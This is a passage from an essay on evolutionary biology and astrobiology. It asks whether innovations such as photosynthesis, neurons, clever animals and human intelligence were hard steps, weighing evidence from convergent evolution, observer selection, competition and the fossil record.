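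A photosynthetic amoeba called *Paulinella* shows how a second origin might go unnoticed. The chloroplasts of plants and algae descend from a bacterium that a host cell absorbed more than a billion years ago. The ancestors of *Paulinella* absorbed a different bacterium of the same general kind only 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had widely treated the first event as unique, but some now count the result of the second as another, developing chloroplast. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues argue that if these amoebae had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise their fossils as a second origin.

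The Poisson model used earlier for clever animals gives an idea of how much lost lineages matter, with the same averages of 3 origins per planet for an easy innovation and 0.01 for a hard one. With a perfect record, the chance of finding no origin besides the observers' own is 5% if the innovation is easy and 99% if it is hard, so a single origin favours "hard" by about 20 to 1. If only one lineage in ten leaves a recognisable trace, those chances rise to 74% and 99.9%, and the ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1. One in ten is arbitrary, and the true fraction could be even lower after a billion years of extinction.

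Competition can also hide how easily an innovation evolves, because the first lineage to evolve it may fill the available niches before a later, less efficient version can get established. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) modelled the use of light for energy, which has evolved exactly twice. One system uses chlorophyll in large protein complexes, and the other uses a single small protein with one molecule of the pigment retinal. They calculated how much energy each system could capture per unit of protein and per unit of light. Chlorophyll did better on both measures in dim light, and retinal did better on both in light brighter than about 5% of the strongest sunlight in the model. A new third system would at first be less efficient than one of these two at every light level, and would soon disappear, however easily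 it could evolve. The model is good evidence that competition would block a third system, but it doesn't show whether one ever began to evolve.

An innovation may destroy the conditions that produced it, which Mills and colleagues call "pulling up the ladder". Life began in an atmosphere without oxygen and may have needed such an atmosphere to start. Photosynthetic microbes later added oxygen to the air, which could have prevented life from beginning again while allowing existing life to continue.

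These explanations do not fit every candidate equally well. Some biologists have suggested that the ancestors of living eukaryotes outcompeted other lineages that were evolving similar cells, but critics have called this "ecologically naive". Even where the explanations fit, they only remove a piece of evidence that the step was hard. If an innovation could not have happened again, observers will find one origin whether it was easy or hard, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Someone who reasons by SSA should then be unsure how hard the early prerequisites were, because the explanations give no reason to think they were easy.

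The possibility of competition does not weaken the evidence from octopuses and crows. Complex learning evolved in several lineages even though others already had it, so competition evidently did not always prevent it. If competition did prevent it in some lineages, the number that have complex learning understates how readily it evolves.

### Hard steps with delays between them

In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson (2025) defends the model as still useful and viable, but revises it to allow for a slowly changing planet. A hard step may begin a transformation that must finish before the next step can happen. Watson puts the delay between the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis and the first great rise in oxygen at about half a billion years. The delay between the first eukaryotes and the changes that led to large animals was a billion years or more.

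If the delays add up to $\Delta$ in a window of length $T$, the steps have only $T - \Delta$ in which to occur at random. The last of $n$ steps falls on average $n/(n+1)$ of the way through this free time. Adding the delays back gives its average date:

$$\bar{t}_n = \frac{n}{n+1}(T - \Delta) + \Delta = \frac{nT + \Delta}{n+1}$$

With a window of 5.7 billion years and delays of 1.5 billion, humans should appear at 4.3 billion years if there were two hard steps and at 4.65 billion if there were three. On this version's timeline they appeared at about 4.6 billion, so the best fit drops from four steps to two or three. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotic cells and humans. Carter's list included the appearance of large animals, but Watson's has no hard step between the first eukaryotes and humans. If that is right, a fish-level brain needed no extraordinary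 luck once eukaryotes existed. But Watson chose these candidates partly because they seem to have happened only once, so the doubts about lost lineages and competition apply to them too.

Watson accepts that one can also defend an account based only on slow, predictable change, and describes how observing other planets could distinguish it from one with hard steps. Most planets with life should eventually develop oxygen-rich air if there were no hard steps, but almost none will if photosynthesis was one. Astronomers would need to look for a gas such as methane alongside the oxygen, because oxygen can also build up without life.

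Other recent papers mention the dispute without settling it. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes the alternative as a model based on geobiology that implies no hard steps. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) says that criticism by Mills and colleagues has weakened the impact of "grabby aliens", a theory by Hanson and others that relies on a contested assumption about how evolution proceeds.

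### How soon brains followed oxygen

Environmental windows also feature in an argument that animal brains were easy to evolve. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quoted the computer scientist Richard Sutton as saying that anyone who matched a squirrel's intelligence would be most of the way to human-level AI. Patel then suggested that evolution had reached squirrel intelligence about 600 million years ago, right after the Cambrian explosion, and that a rise in oxygen had triggered this. He reasoned that if the algorithm for this intelligence appeared as soon as there was enough oxygen, it might be quite simple, but allowed that the speed might have been an accident.

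The dates are wrong, because the Cambrian period began about 539 million years ago and mammals, including squirrels, first appeared no earlier than about 225 million years ago. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) dates even land vertebrates to only about 340 million years ago. Patel's argument therefore applies to a fish-level brain at most, which appeared about 300 million years before the first mammal.

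Karpathy, an AI researcher, answered that it is hard to tell, but suggested looking at how long evolution seems to have been stuck and how often intelligence evolved. Bacteria and similar microbes existed for two billion years without producing anything like an animal, and Karpathy saw no comparable bottleneck between animals and intelligence. Ravens are clever but have brains quite unlike ours, which Karpathy called "a slight indication" that intelligence evolved more than once. Earlier in the conversation, however, Karpathy had found it surprising that evolution produced a creature able to accumulate culture and knowledge.

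With the squirrel removed, a more modest claim remains, that nervous systems appeared soon after the air allowed them. Suppose that a rise in oxygen opened a window for animals 600 million years ago, and that the window will close in a billion years. It is then 1.6 billion years long. Suppose also that the waypoint is the nervous system of the first bilaterians, which evolved about 570 million years ago, 30 million years after the window opened. If this was the first of $n$ hard steps in the window, the chance that it came so early is

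$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{0.03}{1.6}\right)^n$$

The table gives the results for one, two and three hard steps, and for a later waypoint or an earlier rise in oxygen.

| Window opened | Waypoint | One hard step | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million years ago | First bilaterians, 570 million years ago | 1.9% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 600 million years ago | Known fish, 520 million years ago | 5.0% | 9.8% | 14% |
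| 1.4 billion years ago | First bilaterians, 570 million years ago | 35% | 57% | 72% |

A step that typically took 30 million years would come this early 63% of the time, so the dates in the first row are 11 to 34 times as likely for such a step as for a hard one. Promptness can therefore be evidence that a step was not hard, even if the step is a prerequisite.

But the result depends on when the air first had enough oxygen for animals, which nobody knows. Studies of living animals suggest they need between 0.1% and 1% of today's level. Some estimates put the atmosphere above that threshold by 1.4 billion years ago, while others put it near or below it until about the time animals evolved. If the earlier date is right, the same argument supports the opposite conclusion, because a step that typically took 30 million years would almost never take 830 million.

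The idea of an oxygen threshold may be misleading. In one experiment, clusters of yeast cells evolved to be much larger with no oxygen or with 72% of today's level, but stayed close to their original size with 27%. Some oxygen might therefore have been worse for early multicellular life than none. Mills and colleagues caution that yeast may be a poor guide to animals, because the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had whip-like flagella that could have moved oxygenated water past the cells.

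Choosing the window after seeing when animals appeared is also risky. Oxygen is only one of many proposed triggers, along with growing supplies of nutrients, cooler seas, global glaciations and modern plate tectonics. If ten such changes occurred at random times over a period of 1.6 billion years, about 17% of randomly chosen dates would fall within 30 million years after at least one of them. A fair test would fix the oxygen requirement and the date of the rise in oxygen without using the date of the first animals.

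### Hard steps that had to happen quickly

Even if a step really happened promptly, that might not show it was easy. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extended the hard-steps model to include catastrophes that undo earlier steps. In their main runs, each step was expected to take a thousand times as long as the planet stays habitable. When catastrophes could undo the first two of six steps and struck 100 times per habitable period on average, the first three steps happened almost together. When complex life was more vulnerable than simple life, the steps came faster and faster towards the present.

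Normally a hard step only has to happen before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A vulnerable lineage also has to reach its next step before a catastrophe strikes. If catastrophes occur at a rate $\mu$, the average wait for that step in successful histories is about $1/\mu$, no matter how improbable the step is.

This could undermine the evidence from the short gap between the first nervous systems and the first known fish. The gap of about 60 million years favoured an easy step over a hard one by about 12 to 1. But if catastrophes able to kill every animal with a nervous system struck every 60 million years on average, a hard step would take less than 60 million years in 63% of successful histories. A step that typically takes 60 million years would finish that quickly just as often, so the gap would no longer favour either.

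Such a high rate seems unlikely. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall cite estimates that gamma-ray bursts, flashes of radiation from space, cause one mass extinction every 170 million to 13.8 billion years. Mass extinctions also leave many animals alive. But a fossil record with few catastrophes would be weak evidence against a high rate, since observers mostly descend from lineages that escaped them.

Dead ends speed up hard steps in the same way, and may be more relevant to brains. If a poor kind of nervous system usually filled every niche within 60 million years, a better kind would have to evolve before then or never. So competition can make a hard innovation look quick, as well as making an easy one look unique.

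The acceleration towards the present also weakens the inference that few hard steps probably happened in the last 500 million years. That inference assumes evenly spaced steps. If complex life is easier to destroy than simple life, there could have been several in that time, perhaps including the move onto land and the growth of large brains.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall do not believe that catastrophes alone delayed human evolution. Gamma-ray bursts mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, yet eukaryotes took well over a billion years to emerge. Animals have also been large enough for a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall prefer Carter's explanation, but they did not test it against a slow rise in oxygen, which could account for the long delay before eukaryotes and animals. Oxygen explains less of the most recent delay, since the air has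 been breathable for humans for about 400 million years.

### Whether Earth's record speaks for other planets

In their letters to *Inference* (2022), Hanson and Lineweaver also disagree about whether the odds of advanced life on Earth are evidence about the odds elsewhere. Hanson supposes that the chance $R$ of a planet producing life at our technological level varies from planet to planet. Planets with a high $R$ succeed more often, so Earth is like a random draw from all planets weighted by $R$. Hanson assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of $R$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Weighting by $R$ then raises the median $R$ from $e^{\mu}$ to $e^{\mu + \sigma^2}$.

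Earth's odds therefore constrain the odds elsewhere, as Hanson says. But a successful planet may be unrepresentative. By the same formula, if $\sigma$ is 3, the typical successful planet has a chance about 8,000 times as high as that of the typical planet overall.

Hanson also argues from the absence of visible aliens. Suppose a planet at our level has at least one chance in a million of producing a civilisation visible across its galaxy within ten million years. Our galaxy has about 200 billion stars and no such civilisation that we can see. Even if the expected number of these civilisations were as high as a thousand, which Hanson generously allows, fewer than one star in 200 could have had a planet that reached our level by ten million years ago. Extending the argument to the nearest hundred thousand galaxies lowers the limit to one star in 200,000. This would rule out intelligence evolving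 very easily, but it would still allow a very wide range of difficulty.

Lineweaver replies by restating Hanson's first argument with species in place of planets. In this version, humans have an $R$ of 1 and every other species has an $R$ of 0, so it would be absurd to treat humans as typical. Continents without human ancestors had tens of millions of years to produce something like us and did not. Lineweaver thinks expecting humans on other planets makes no more sense than expecting Asian elephants there.

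This is a good reply to anyone who expects to find our species elsewhere. It is less effective against the waypoint argument, which depends only on certain abilities recurring. Any species is unique when described in enough detail, even if evolution could easily produce its abilities. Lineweaver also objects to ranking living things by level, and asks whether sparrows or frogs rank higher. That objection does apply to terms like "insect-level" and "fish-level", and is another reason to compare specific abilities.

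Lineweaver also points out the same limit on evidence from convergence that applied to octopuses and crows. Traits may recur on Earth because different lineages inherited the same underlying machinery (deep homology), which life on another planet might lack.

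## Prerequisites that were themselves selected

Bees, fish and octopuses inherited working nerve cells from the same worm-like ancestor as people. Observer selection may have guaranteed that we would find such an ancestor in our past, however unlikely it was to evolve. What the other lineages evolved afterwards may look easy only because they started from that ancestor. In Shulman's version of this worry, observer selection picked out an ancestor whose brain was unusually easy to extend.

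To see which part of the problem the side branches address, split the chance of clever animals evolving on a planet into four factors:

$$P(\text{clever animals}) = P(E) \times P(N \mid E) \times P(A \mid N) \times P(C \mid A)$$

Here $E$ is a suitable planet and environment, and $N$ is the evolution of cells, genomes and neurons. $A$ is an ancestor with a nervous system that evolution can readily extend, and $C$ is at least one clever lineage among its descendants. Each factor is conditional on the earlier ones. Bees and octopuses mainly help to estimate the last factor.

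Many clever lineages would be no better evidence about $P(E)$ than one, because every animal on Earth shares the background conditions that Shulman and Bostrom list, such as the Earth's geology. Multiple lineages are slightly more promising as evidence about neurons.

### Whether neurons evolved once or twice

Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that nervous systems evolved only once. That claim has since been disputed because of comb jellies, or ctenophores, which are transparent marine predators.

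The dispute does not directly affect the standard waypoints. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, bilaterians and cnidarians (the group that includes jellyfish and corals) almost certainly inherited their neurons from a common ancestor. Insects, fish, octopuses and people therefore share one origin of neurons, however neurons arose in comb jellies.

The case for a second origin began with genes. In *The ctenophore genome and the evolutionary origins of neural systems* (2014), Moroz and colleagues described the genome of the comb jelly *Pleurobrachia*. This genome and that of another comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis*, lack genes that other animals with neurons and muscles generally have, as Mohri and Watanabe explain in *Neuromuscular organization of the benthic ctenophore, Vallicula multiformis* (2024). *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* adds that comb jellies have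 unusually structured synapses and many signalling molecules found nowhere else, but few of the small transmitter molecules common in other nervous systems.

In most animals, neurons are separate cells that pass signals across synapses. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of the nerve net of a young *Mnemiopsis*, a ctenophore. The five nerve-net neurons they traced shared one continuous outer membrane and had no synapses between them. The team also injected dye into one cell of two-cell embryos. The dye later appeared throughout the nerve net but in only half of the rest of the body, as expected if the net is continuous. Burkhardt and colleagues suggest that the resemblance to other animals' nerve nets may be superficial, but they do not claim to settle how many times neurons evolved.

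Jokura, Jasek and colleagues (2026), in *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst*, found a second kind of fused neuron when they mapped 1,011 cells in and around the animal's gravity-sensing organ. These neurons have several nuclei each, and they do form synapses, with one another and with the cells that support the organ's weight. Comb jellies therefore use synapses in some places but not in others. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* counts fused neurons as further support for a separate origin, but considers them more likely to be a later specialisation, since a few cnidarians and bilaterians also have them. If so, the fusion is weak evidence about how comb-jelly neurons began, and the argument for a separate origin depends mostly on the genes and transmitters.

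The animal family tree might show how many times neurons evolved, but biologists disagree about which branch split off first. Sponges have no neurons, and neither do placozoans, which are tiny, flat marine animals. If sponges branched off first, neurons could have evolved once, after that split. If comb jellies branched off first, either neurons evolved twice or the earliest animals had them and the ancestors of sponges and placozoans lost them.

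Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* recounts nearly two decades of disagreement over which animal lineage branched off first. A genomic study in 2008 unexpectedly pointed to comb jellies, and dozens of later papers have supported either them or sponges. The first two branchings may have been less than five million years apart, leaving few genetic changes to distinguish them, and 600 million years of later change have obscured those. A 2023 study found that comb jellies and single-celled relatives of animals share chromosome arrangements that sponges, jellyfish and bilaterians lack, which would mean comb jellies branched off first. Richard Copley challenged its statistics in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies* (2025). In November 2025 a paper in *Science* cautiously favored sponges, but other biologists found errors in the analysis. The journal's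 editor, Thorp, withdrew it at its authors' request in *Retraction of Research Article* (2026). One of the critics says that the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. In *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life*, Spang and Pisani (2026) say the only certainty is that the discussion is far from closed.

Even if biologists agreed on the animal tree, they would still have to decide whether neurons originated twice or were lost several times. According to Mills and colleagues, Barrow and Tipler proposed that a trait that depends on many genes is unlikely to disappear from a lineage without leaving traces. Sponges and placozoans do carry genes for building synapses and making neurotransmitters, according to *Evolution of glial cells*. But these genes could be remnants of lost neurons, or they could predate neurons and have been used later to build them in other animals.

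If neurons evolved only once, they are an ordinary prerequisite, and insects and octopuses add nothing because they inherited theirs.

If neurons evolved twice, comb jellies are a side branch that evolved its nervous system independently. On the Poisson model used for clever animals, a definite second origin would favour the hypothesis that neurons evolve easily by about 95 to 1. A 50% chance that comb jellies inherited their neurons would cut this to about 2 to 1, as the same chance of inheritance did for the forebrain circuits of birds. Even a definite second origin would have started from an animal that already had synapse genes, so it would not show how hard it was to evolve those genes or the eukaryotic cell.

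A second origin would also raise doubts about how readily neurons lead to brains. Comb jellies hunt and steer well, but they have not evolved a centralised brain in more than 500 million years. Observers must descend from animals whose neurons could form a brain, so only the comb jellies' neurons would be an unbiased sample of how far nerve nets can be extended. Their failure to evolve a brain would be about twice as likely if hardly any kinds of neuron led to brains as it would be if half did. A second origin would therefore make neurons in general look easier to evolve, but it would also be weak evidence that few kinds can form brains. Comb jellies may simply have had little use for one.

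### What a hidden feature of the ancestor would have to do

The worm may also have had a useful feature that nobody has noticed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with eyes. Mills and colleagues recount that image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, which led the biologist Ernst Mayr to conclude that evolving them is "not at all improbable". The eyes of people, octopuses and fruit flies have very different anatomy, but they all detect light with proteins called opsins and share regulatory genes such as PAX6, which helps control how eyes develop. The last common ancestor of these animals already had both the opsins and the regulatory genes.

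The forty origins of eyes are excellent evidence that eyes evolve easily in animals that have opsins and PAX6, but no evidence of how easily opsins or PAX6 evolve. Similarly, some obscure genetic or physiological mechanism in the worm might have made little difference at the time but been essential to every clever animal that came later.

This hypothesis requires more than a rare ancestor. Suppose an ancestor with the hidden feature arises on only one in a million planets with simple nervous systems, and those planets average three clever lineages each. As before, each clever lineage has the same small chance of leading to observers. Whether observers should expect to find another clever lineage on their planet depends on how often clever lineages evolve without the feature.

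| Average number of clever lineages without the feature | Chance that observers find another clever lineage |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 3 in a million | 48% |
| 1 in a billion | 95% |

In the top row, the feature makes clever lineages 300 times as common, but ancestors without it outnumber ancestors with it by a million to one. Most observers therefore descend from ordinary ancestors and have no clever neighbours. So octopuses count against a rare feature that was merely very helpful, but not against one without which cleverness is almost impossible. A sceptic who attributes octopus intelligence to extraordinary luck in the ancestor has to believe that bees, octopuses and vertebrates all needed the same thing and that nothing else would have worked nearly as well.

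Nobody has identified such a feature. Working out what the ancestor's brain was like is one way to look for it. The Transmitter's *The three-banded panther worm rewrites brain evolution* (2026) describes a marine predator the size of a grain of rice, whose lineage split from that of insects and humans about 550 million years ago. Its nerve cells cluster in its head, but they do not form specialised regions as they do in other bilaterians. If early bilaterians were like this, specialised regions evolved later and the shared inheritance was modest. But the panther worm's lineage branched off before the last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived, so that ancestor could have acquired such regions after the split. The panther worm's ancestors could also have had specialised regions and lost them.

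### A shared plan for learning centres

A more definite candidate is an ancestral learning centre that became the mushroom bodies of insects and the pallium of vertebrates. Much of the evidence comes from *Platynereis*, a marine relative of earthworms that also has mushroom bodies. *Evolution of bilaterian central nervous systems* reviews extensive comparisons showing that several of the same genes are active in similar positions in the worm's mushroom bodies and the vertebrate pallium. The functions are similar too. *Whole-head recording of chemosensory activity in the marine annelid Platynereis dumerilii* found that cells in the worm's mushroom bodies respond to chemicals in the water. Insects store memories of smells in their mushroom bodies, and mammals form such memories in the pallium.

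But many animals between these groups have nothing similar. *Molecular and morphological analysis of the developing nemertean brain indicates convergent evolution* notes that whole groups of segmented worms lack mushroom bodies, and calls a homology based on two such distant branches highly tentative at best. According to *The velvet worm brain unveils homologies and evolutionary novelties across panarthropods*, biologists have not fully settled whether mushroom bodies are homologous even across arthropods. Mantis shrimps have mushroom bodies much like those of insects, but *An insect-like mushroom body in a crustacean brain* found no clear evidence of them in related crustaceans, and allows for either convergence or repeated loss.

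Loss is a serious possibility, and Heuer, Müller and colleagues (2010) favour it for segmented worms in *Comparative neuroanatomy suggests repeated reduction of neuroarchitectural complexity in Annelida*. But *Five Breakthroughs* describes a general consensus that the pallium emerged with the first vertebrates, and that their predecessors had simpler brains like that of amphioxus, a small fish-like animal. A shared plan would therefore require a good deal of loss or simplification, while separate origins would require similar genes to have been used in similar places more than once.

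If bees did inherit such a plan, their learning is weaker evidence that learning centres are easy to evolve. But *Lophotrochozoan neuroanatomy* notes that the complex brains of octopuses and their relatives contain no mushroom bodies. Unless octopuses transformed the ancestral centre beyond recognition, they became clever without it, so not every clever animal needed it.

### Side branches that observers needed

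A prerequisite for human existence need not have evolved in our own ancestors. Barrow and Tipler emphasised that hard steps can occur on other branches, and Mills and colleagues point out that one of their five popular candidates, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, evolved in bacteria on another branch. Finding those bacteria is therefore no better evidence that this photosynthesis evolves easily than finding neurons in our own heads is evidence that neurons do.

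Insects may be a milder case. The anthropologist Matt Cartmill proposed that early primates evolved grasping hands and forward-facing eyes to catch insects among fine branches. Robert Sussman instead linked these traits to the fruit and flowers of flowering plants, many of which depend on insects for pollination. Under either proposal, insects would have helped shape the lineage that led to people. Much earlier, predation by arthropods in Cambrian seas may have selected for fish with better senses.

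But observers could perhaps have evolved without insects. Wind, birds and bats also pollinate plants, early primates could have eaten other small animals, and observers did not have to be primates. If insects made observers ten times as likely, finding insects on Earth would still favour the hypothesis that insect-level cognition evolves easily, but by about 11 to 1 on the earlier figures instead of 90 to 1.

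Primates also depended more on the presence of insects than on their intelligence. A beetle can pollinate a flower by accident, and a grub's intelligence doesn't affect how nourishing it is. Some plants do rely on bees' ability to learn and remember flowers, so that ability may have mattered to the evolution of observers, but it is hard to see how bees' ability to match abstract patterns could have.

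Octopuses are the safest evidence in this respect, because human ancestors left the sea more than 300 million years ago and their evolution since then does not seem to have depended on octopuses.

### Offshoots and the end-Cretaceous extinction

Abilities that an animal inherited from the lineage leading to humans are not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, but abilities it evolved after splitting off can be. Critics are therefore right only about inherited abilities when they dismiss all animals as offshoots that any planet with intelligence would have. If evolution went from the worm to humans in 100 small increments of some ability, an offshoot that left the human line after 90 and has reached 92 would have evolved only two independently, so it would be little evidence of how easy the ability is to evolve. An offshoot that left after 5 and has reached 50 would have evolved 45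 independently, so it would be much stronger evidence. A chimpanzee is like the first offshoot and an octopus is like the second. Intelligence is not really a single scale, but the same reasoning works for each ability separately.

A better version of the objection is that one event can affect many lineages after they have split. About 66 million years ago, a mass extinction killed all the dinosaurs except birds. If large dinosaurs had kept other animals from becoming more intelligent, then elephants, crows and people may all owe their intelligence to the same event. Any observers would then have that event in their past, so clever elephants and crows would be weaker evidence than they seem.

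This worry draws on old data about the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. On the traditional figures that *Necdin* repeats, mammals that lived alongside the dinosaurs had an EQ of about 0.25, compared with more than 7 for humans, and mammal brains grew rapidly after the dinosaurs went extinct. In charts that cover hundreds of millions of years, the extinction looks like the trigger for this growth.

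The fossils weaken that impression. Mammals' bodies grew quickly after the extinction, and *Placental crises* describes an exponential rise in their maximum size, but their brains took longer to grow. The early Paleocene mammal *Onychodectes* still had a small neocortex confined to part of the top of its brain, according to *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) 'Archaic' Mammal*. *Recurrent loss of HMGCS2* reports that *Moeritherium*, an early relative of elephants, had a brain only about a fifth of the expected size. Its lineage split from that of other elephant relatives about 43 million years ago, more than 20 million years after the extinction. The ancestor of whales and dolphins had an EQ of about 1.4, and dolphins later reached 3.7.

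*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* points out that large brains evolved at different times in different groups, some of which have long separate histories. The extinction of the large dinosaurs may have removed an obstacle, but each lineage still had to evolve its own large brain. Elephants and dolphins therefore remain evidence that large brains are fairly easy for mammals to evolve in a world without large dinosaurs. Even if observers could evolve only after a mass extinction, that would not make them extraordinarily rare. Earth has had five major mass extinctions in roughly 500 million years, although a different one might not have had the same effect.

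The early waypoints are even less exposed. Fish had existed for about 450 million years before this extinction and insects for more than 300 million, so any abilities they already had cannot depend on it. Octopuses are harder to judge. Soft brains seldom fossilise, so nobody knows when their ancestors became clever.

This leaves the conditional claim that, given a planet like Earth and an animal with whatever the worm had, $P(C \mid A)$ is reasonably high. The other three factors could still make the product as small as the 1 in $10^{1000}$ of Hard Intelligence, so someone can accept all the evidence from octopuses and still suspect that the first neurons were the improbable part.

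## Whether the argument reaches mammals, apes and humans

Octopuses and crows are good evidence that learning, memory and tool use evolve easily from a simple worm, but neither animal can do mathematics. Evidence from separate lineages weakens at higher waypoints, and almost none is left at human level. The case for easy evolution of human intelligence therefore has to rely on dates and on explanations of why no other species rivals humans.

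### Fewer cases and closer relatives

Humans descend from the first mammals, as they do from the first fish, so the existence of mammal-level brains on Earth is almost no evidence of how easily such brains evolve. The evidence has to come from animals that reached a similar level independently.

| Level | Separate cases | What they inherited in common with people |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | Crows and parrots; octopuses, if their brains are comparable | For birds, an early land vertebrate's brain; for octopuses, a very simple nervous system |
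| Apes | Crows, parrots, dolphins, elephants and some monkeys | For dolphins and elephants, a mammal's brain; for monkeys, a primate's |
| Humans | No living species; perhaps Neanderthals | Almost everything |

The species most closely related to us had the least left to evolve after their lines split from ours. Capuchins, South American monkeys that crack nuts with stones, evolved large brains separately from apes. Their last common ancestor with apes lived more than 36 million years ago, and its brain was no larger for its body than that of a tarsier, a small solitary primate. But that ancestor already had a primate's hands and eyesight, so capuchins are no evidence of how easily those evolve. Neanderthals made multi-part tools, used fire and had brains as large as ours, but they had even less left to evolve because their line split from ours only about half a million years ago.

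The abilities at this level are also the ones observers need most. Observers probably could not have evolved without social learning or some means of handling objects, so finding these abilities in human ancestors is almost no evidence that they evolve easily. Human-level intelligence is strictly necessary for observers, so the fact that it evolved on Earth is no evidence at all.

### Whether the first arrival shuts out the rest

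If human-level intelligence evolved easily from animals like crows and elephants, observers might expect it to have evolved several times on their planet. Shulman and Bostrom reply that humans have driven many species extinct, including every other human-like one, and now occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, most observers will be alone on their planets even if their kind of intelligence evolves easily.

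This reply removes most of the evidence from human uniqueness, as competition did for older single-origin innovations.

Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, or even among primates generally, before our species eliminated the others. Researchers still debate whether modern humans caused the Neanderthals' extinction. Even if modern humans did, Neanderthals are evidence only about the last half million years of the evolutionary path to humans.

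Even if the first intelligent species tends to block later ones, that can't explain the absence of every kind of rival. Shulman and Bostrom accept that an intelligent species unable to manipulate the world well enough to make technology might not block others. Most of the clever animals they discuss can handle tools, though whales and dolphins may be exceptions. If human-level minds evolved easily in bodies like a dolphin's, some might be living in the sea today. Their absence is weak evidence that such minds don't evolve easily in those bodies, or at least not quickly.

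Fossil skulls make it unlikely that another species reached human level long ago and vanished, although Mills and colleagues note that even an industrial civilisation hundreds of millions of years old might have left no traces, or only traces that are hard to tell from natural ones. Troodontids, the small bird-like dinosaurs that some palaeontologists imagined evolving into an intelligent "dinosauroid", had brains about as large for their bodies as those of ostriches and chickens. *Kawingasaurus*, a burrowing relative of mammals that lived about 255 million years ago, had an unusually large brain for its time, but that brain was only about half the size expected for a living mammal of its weight.

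### The case for a late hard step

Carter originally proposed two hard steps, the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Mills and colleagues take the second to mean a change in thought and behaviour after the human line split from the chimpanzee line. Every later list of hard steps they surveyed also includes the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

The existence of clever animals is not evidence against a hard step this late. Shulman's slides list three possibilities consistent with it. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, we may descend from an ancestor with an unusually extensible brain because of the selection effect, or there may be a hard step above the level of chimpanzees, crows and octopuses. If there is such a step, we should expect several clever lineages but only one that does science, which is what we find.

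It is hard to say what the breakthrough consisted of. *Communication for collaborative computation* points out that social learning, cooperation, mind reading and culture all occur in other animals, so none of them can mark when the human transition was complete. Only humans have cumulative culture, in which each generation builds on what earlier ones learned.

A combination of abilities can be rare even if each ability is common. If five necessary abilities each occurred independently in one clever lineage in ten, only one in 100,000 would have all five. But these abilities tend to occur together. Dolphins, crows and apes all combine large brains with social lives and some use of tools, so the full combination is probably much more common than that.

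The 2026 paper *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* proposes that the hard part was symbolic language, and compares it with the genetic code. A gene is useless without machinery to translate it, and genes themselves specify that machinery. A word is useless until listeners can interpret it, and people learn to interpret words largely through language. The paper calls a transition an algorithmic bottleneck if three things must become established together: a set of symbols, something to interpret them, and a loop by which the symbols help to maintain the interpreter. Honeybees, which dance to show other bees where to find food, have not passed this bottleneck. They cannot put one dance inside another or dance a negation, and a dance leaves no record for later bees to improve.

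The paper uses a game called the Stag Hunt to explain why a shared code might have trouble getting started. Suppose that a hunter gets 4 units of food from a stag if a partner helps, nothing from trying alone, and 3 from catching a hare, whatever the partner does. If a fraction $x$ of the population hunts stag and partners meet at random, hunting stag pays $4x$ on average and hunting hare pays 3. Stag is the better choice only if

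$$4x > 3, \quad \text{or} \quad x > \tfrac{3}{4}$$

Stag hunting therefore spreads if more than three quarters of the population already does it, and otherwise dies out. A new way of signalling that helps only those who share it likewise has trouble spreading while it is rare.

This makes language look difficult to start, but the difficulty may be modest. In a small, isolated group, a few individuals could push the fraction past the boundary by chance, and the practice could then spread to other groups. The paper presents its account as a conjecture, and the game alone does not show that crossing the boundary takes extraordinary luck. The paper also interprets the structured calls of some birds and whales as a sign that their lineages may linger near the language threshold without crossing it, but the calls would look the same if the lineages were on their way across.

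Mills and colleagues doubt that human intelligence involved any unique breakthrough. They cite a comparative study that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacks precursors in other animals, and they describe a continuum that begins with microbes sensing and responding to their surroundings. A continuum of abilities can still produce a sudden change in results. Culture does not accumulate if each generation forgets more than it discovers, and a slight improvement in teaching or memory could reverse that balance. But if small, ordinary improvements can carry a lineage across such a threshold, crossing it need not be a hard step.

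### How recently clever animals appeared

A stronger argument against a late hard step comes from astrobiology and uses the fossil record. Social, tool-using animals took more than 500 million years to appear after the first animals. They then appeared at least eight times in roughly the last 100 million years: among octopuses and their relatives, parrots, crows, elephants, whales, apes, Old World monkeys and New World monkeys. Humans followed soon afterwards. Our line split from that of chimpanzees less than 10 million years ago, and most of the differences between us and the ancestor we shared with Neanderthals evolved within a few hundred thousand years. On this view, a step that followed its preconditions so quickly was probably not as improbable as the origin of the eukaryotic cell, and most planets with animals should eventually produce a species like ours.

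The recent dates are well supported for mammals. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos had a brain less than half the size expected for a mammal of its weight. Whales' brains became markedly larger relative to their bodies about 35 million years ago, and brains in the dolphin group did so again 15 to 20 million years ago.

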